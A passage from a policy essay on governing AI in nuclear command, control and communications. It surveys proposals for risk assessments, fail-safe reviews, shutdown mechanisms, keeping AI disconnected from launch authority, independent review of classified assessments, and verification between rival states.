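Specialists outside government have proposed measures that cover more of the system. Those at a February 2026 roundtable saw significant room for policy to reduce the risks of AI in NC3, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo, the proposal most focused on measurement, calls for a standard risk assessment covering the AI's false outputs, its operators' behavior, and its resistance to attack. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's policy offices, its research agency DARPA, and the agency that maintains the warheads would write the guidance, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior defense and energy officials coordinate the arsenal. The memo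 sets no threshold that a system must meet, so officials could carry out every test and still have no agreed reason to reject a tool.

In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The organization argues that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the assumptions that engineers can adequately test a technology and that systems behave largely as designed. Such reviews could catch dangers that tests of individual components miss, such as two warning centers depending on the same underlying model.

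Su and colleagues favor combining principles with technical standards. Their proposals include thorough testing, regular review after updates, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, and a shutdown mechanism like the one AI companies promised in 2024 for models that pose intolerable risks. A shutdown is harder to design for a warning center than for a chatbot. Switching off the software during an alarm could leave operators only minutes to do an unfamiliar task, so they would need to rehearse working without it.

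The Arms Control Association proposes firmer rules. Its executive director, Daryl Kimball, said in July 2026 that AI warning tools should remain physically disconnected from launch authority and that AI should not select targets for nuclear war plans. Under the proposal, governments would also report regularly to a standing group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. In September, Kimball added independent audits to the proposal. The association and two partners are also preparing a list of specific safety options in a project called *Firebreaks*.

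Most of these initiatives call for rules or procedures, but the Federation's memo calls for measured performance. Slotkin's waiver comes closest to a numerical limit, though it applies only to non-nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan remain unusual in calling for a maximum probability of launch.

### Rules and measured performance

The main argument for rules is that they can work even when the risk estimates are wrong. If a warning model has no connection to the launch system, nobody needs to estimate how often the model would send a launch signal. Rules are also simple to explain and comparatively easy to inspect, and a contractor cannot use an optimistic fault tree to get around them. Shanahan writes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations.

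But an organization can follow a rule and still be unsafe. Case B satisfies every launch ban described above because a human makes the decision, yet it still has a shared cause of failure. Evaluators can measure whether a rule achieves its purpose. If the rule requires two independent sources, they can count how often both are wrong together. If it requires human review, they can count the errors that reviewers miss, although experiments show how much that figure depends on the setting.

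Developers may tune a system to the tests used to measure it, and officials may use a system in a crisis because it scored well in peacetime. For warning and planning tools, the most important figures are also the hardest to obtain. Officials therefore have good reason to be much more cautious about using measurements to exempt a system from a rule than about using them to tighten the rule or withdraw the system.

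Reactor regulators combine the two approaches. They keep some requirements fixed whatever a plant's calculated risk, and use PRA to help judge changes. The equivalent in nuclear command would be to require in advance that AI has no connection to launch authority, that a radar check bypasses the AI, and that crews practice a fallback. An assessment would still have to show that a tool meeting these requirements removes more risk than it adds, by a wide margin. If the tool's errors later crossed a stated limit, such as three false tracks in two years, the center would withdraw it without waiting for a new assessment. Setting that limit beforehand matters because officials who depend on a system will find reasons to keep it.

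### Who could check a classified assessment?

The people who know a command system best often have a stake in decisions about where to use AI. Under the Federation's plan, STRATCOM would help write the guidance, apply it and use the tools that passed. STRATCOM's knowledge is indispensable, but someone else should decide whether the evidence is good enough.

Several US bodies with access to classified information could serve as reviewers. The Defense Science Board and the JASON scientists already review weapon safety assessments, and Congress could send auditors from the Government Accountability Office. The Pentagon's testing office has the right expertise if it keeps its staff. Schiff's bill would require developers of autonomous weapons to use technologies and data sources that Defense Department personnel with the right clearance can audit. A similar requirement for warning software would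 be valuable, since reviewers need to see a commercial model's training data to tell whether two tools share a weakness.

A second team could build its own tree from the same records before seeing the first team's probabilities. A disagreement about an input matters little unless it reverses the decision, in which case the official knows to investigate that input. Both teams could still overlook the same risks, particularly if their members trained in the same laboratories.

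A government could keep the tree secret and still publish its method, the names of the reviewing bodies and a coarse result, for example that a tool removes at least five times as much risk as it adds. This would not help a saboteur find a weak point, but it would let Congress ask why a tool that removes only 1.1 times as much risk as it adds had gone into service.

### What could rivals share or verify?

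A country has good reason to want its rival's warning system to be accurate, because a false alarm could lead the rival to launch a nuclear attack on it. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states develop common frameworks for assessing AI risks, and point to past cooperation on the coded locks that keep weapons from arming without authorization. Governments could share test methods, definitions of a near miss and general lessons about how operators fail. They would be less willing to share the signals that fool their detectors, since an attacker could use those signals.

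Verification is much harder. An inspector who found no cable between an AI system and the launch network could not rule out another path, and engineers could change the software the next day. Few governments would allow the inspection anyway. Regular reports to an expert group would reveal intentions and inconsistencies, but a government could leave out its worst incidents.

Some claims can be partly checked. A country knows when it launched its own test missiles, so it could compare those dates with the detections its rival reports. That would test the rival's honesty about real launches, though not about false alarms, and it would reveal something about the rival's sensors. A published law is better evidence than a leader's statement, because repealing it takes time and attracts attention.

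Other measures need little verification. Su and colleagues propose dedicated hotlines for incidents involving AI and suggest that India and Pakistan could particularly benefit. A call that explains an unexpected launch or a strange radar track could settle an alarm within the decision time, and neither side would have to inspect the other's software. The call would help only if leaders believed the explanation, and an attacker would give a false one. Su and colleagues consider a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic while relations are so poor, and expect more from bilateral talks and existing meetings on reducing nuclear risk.
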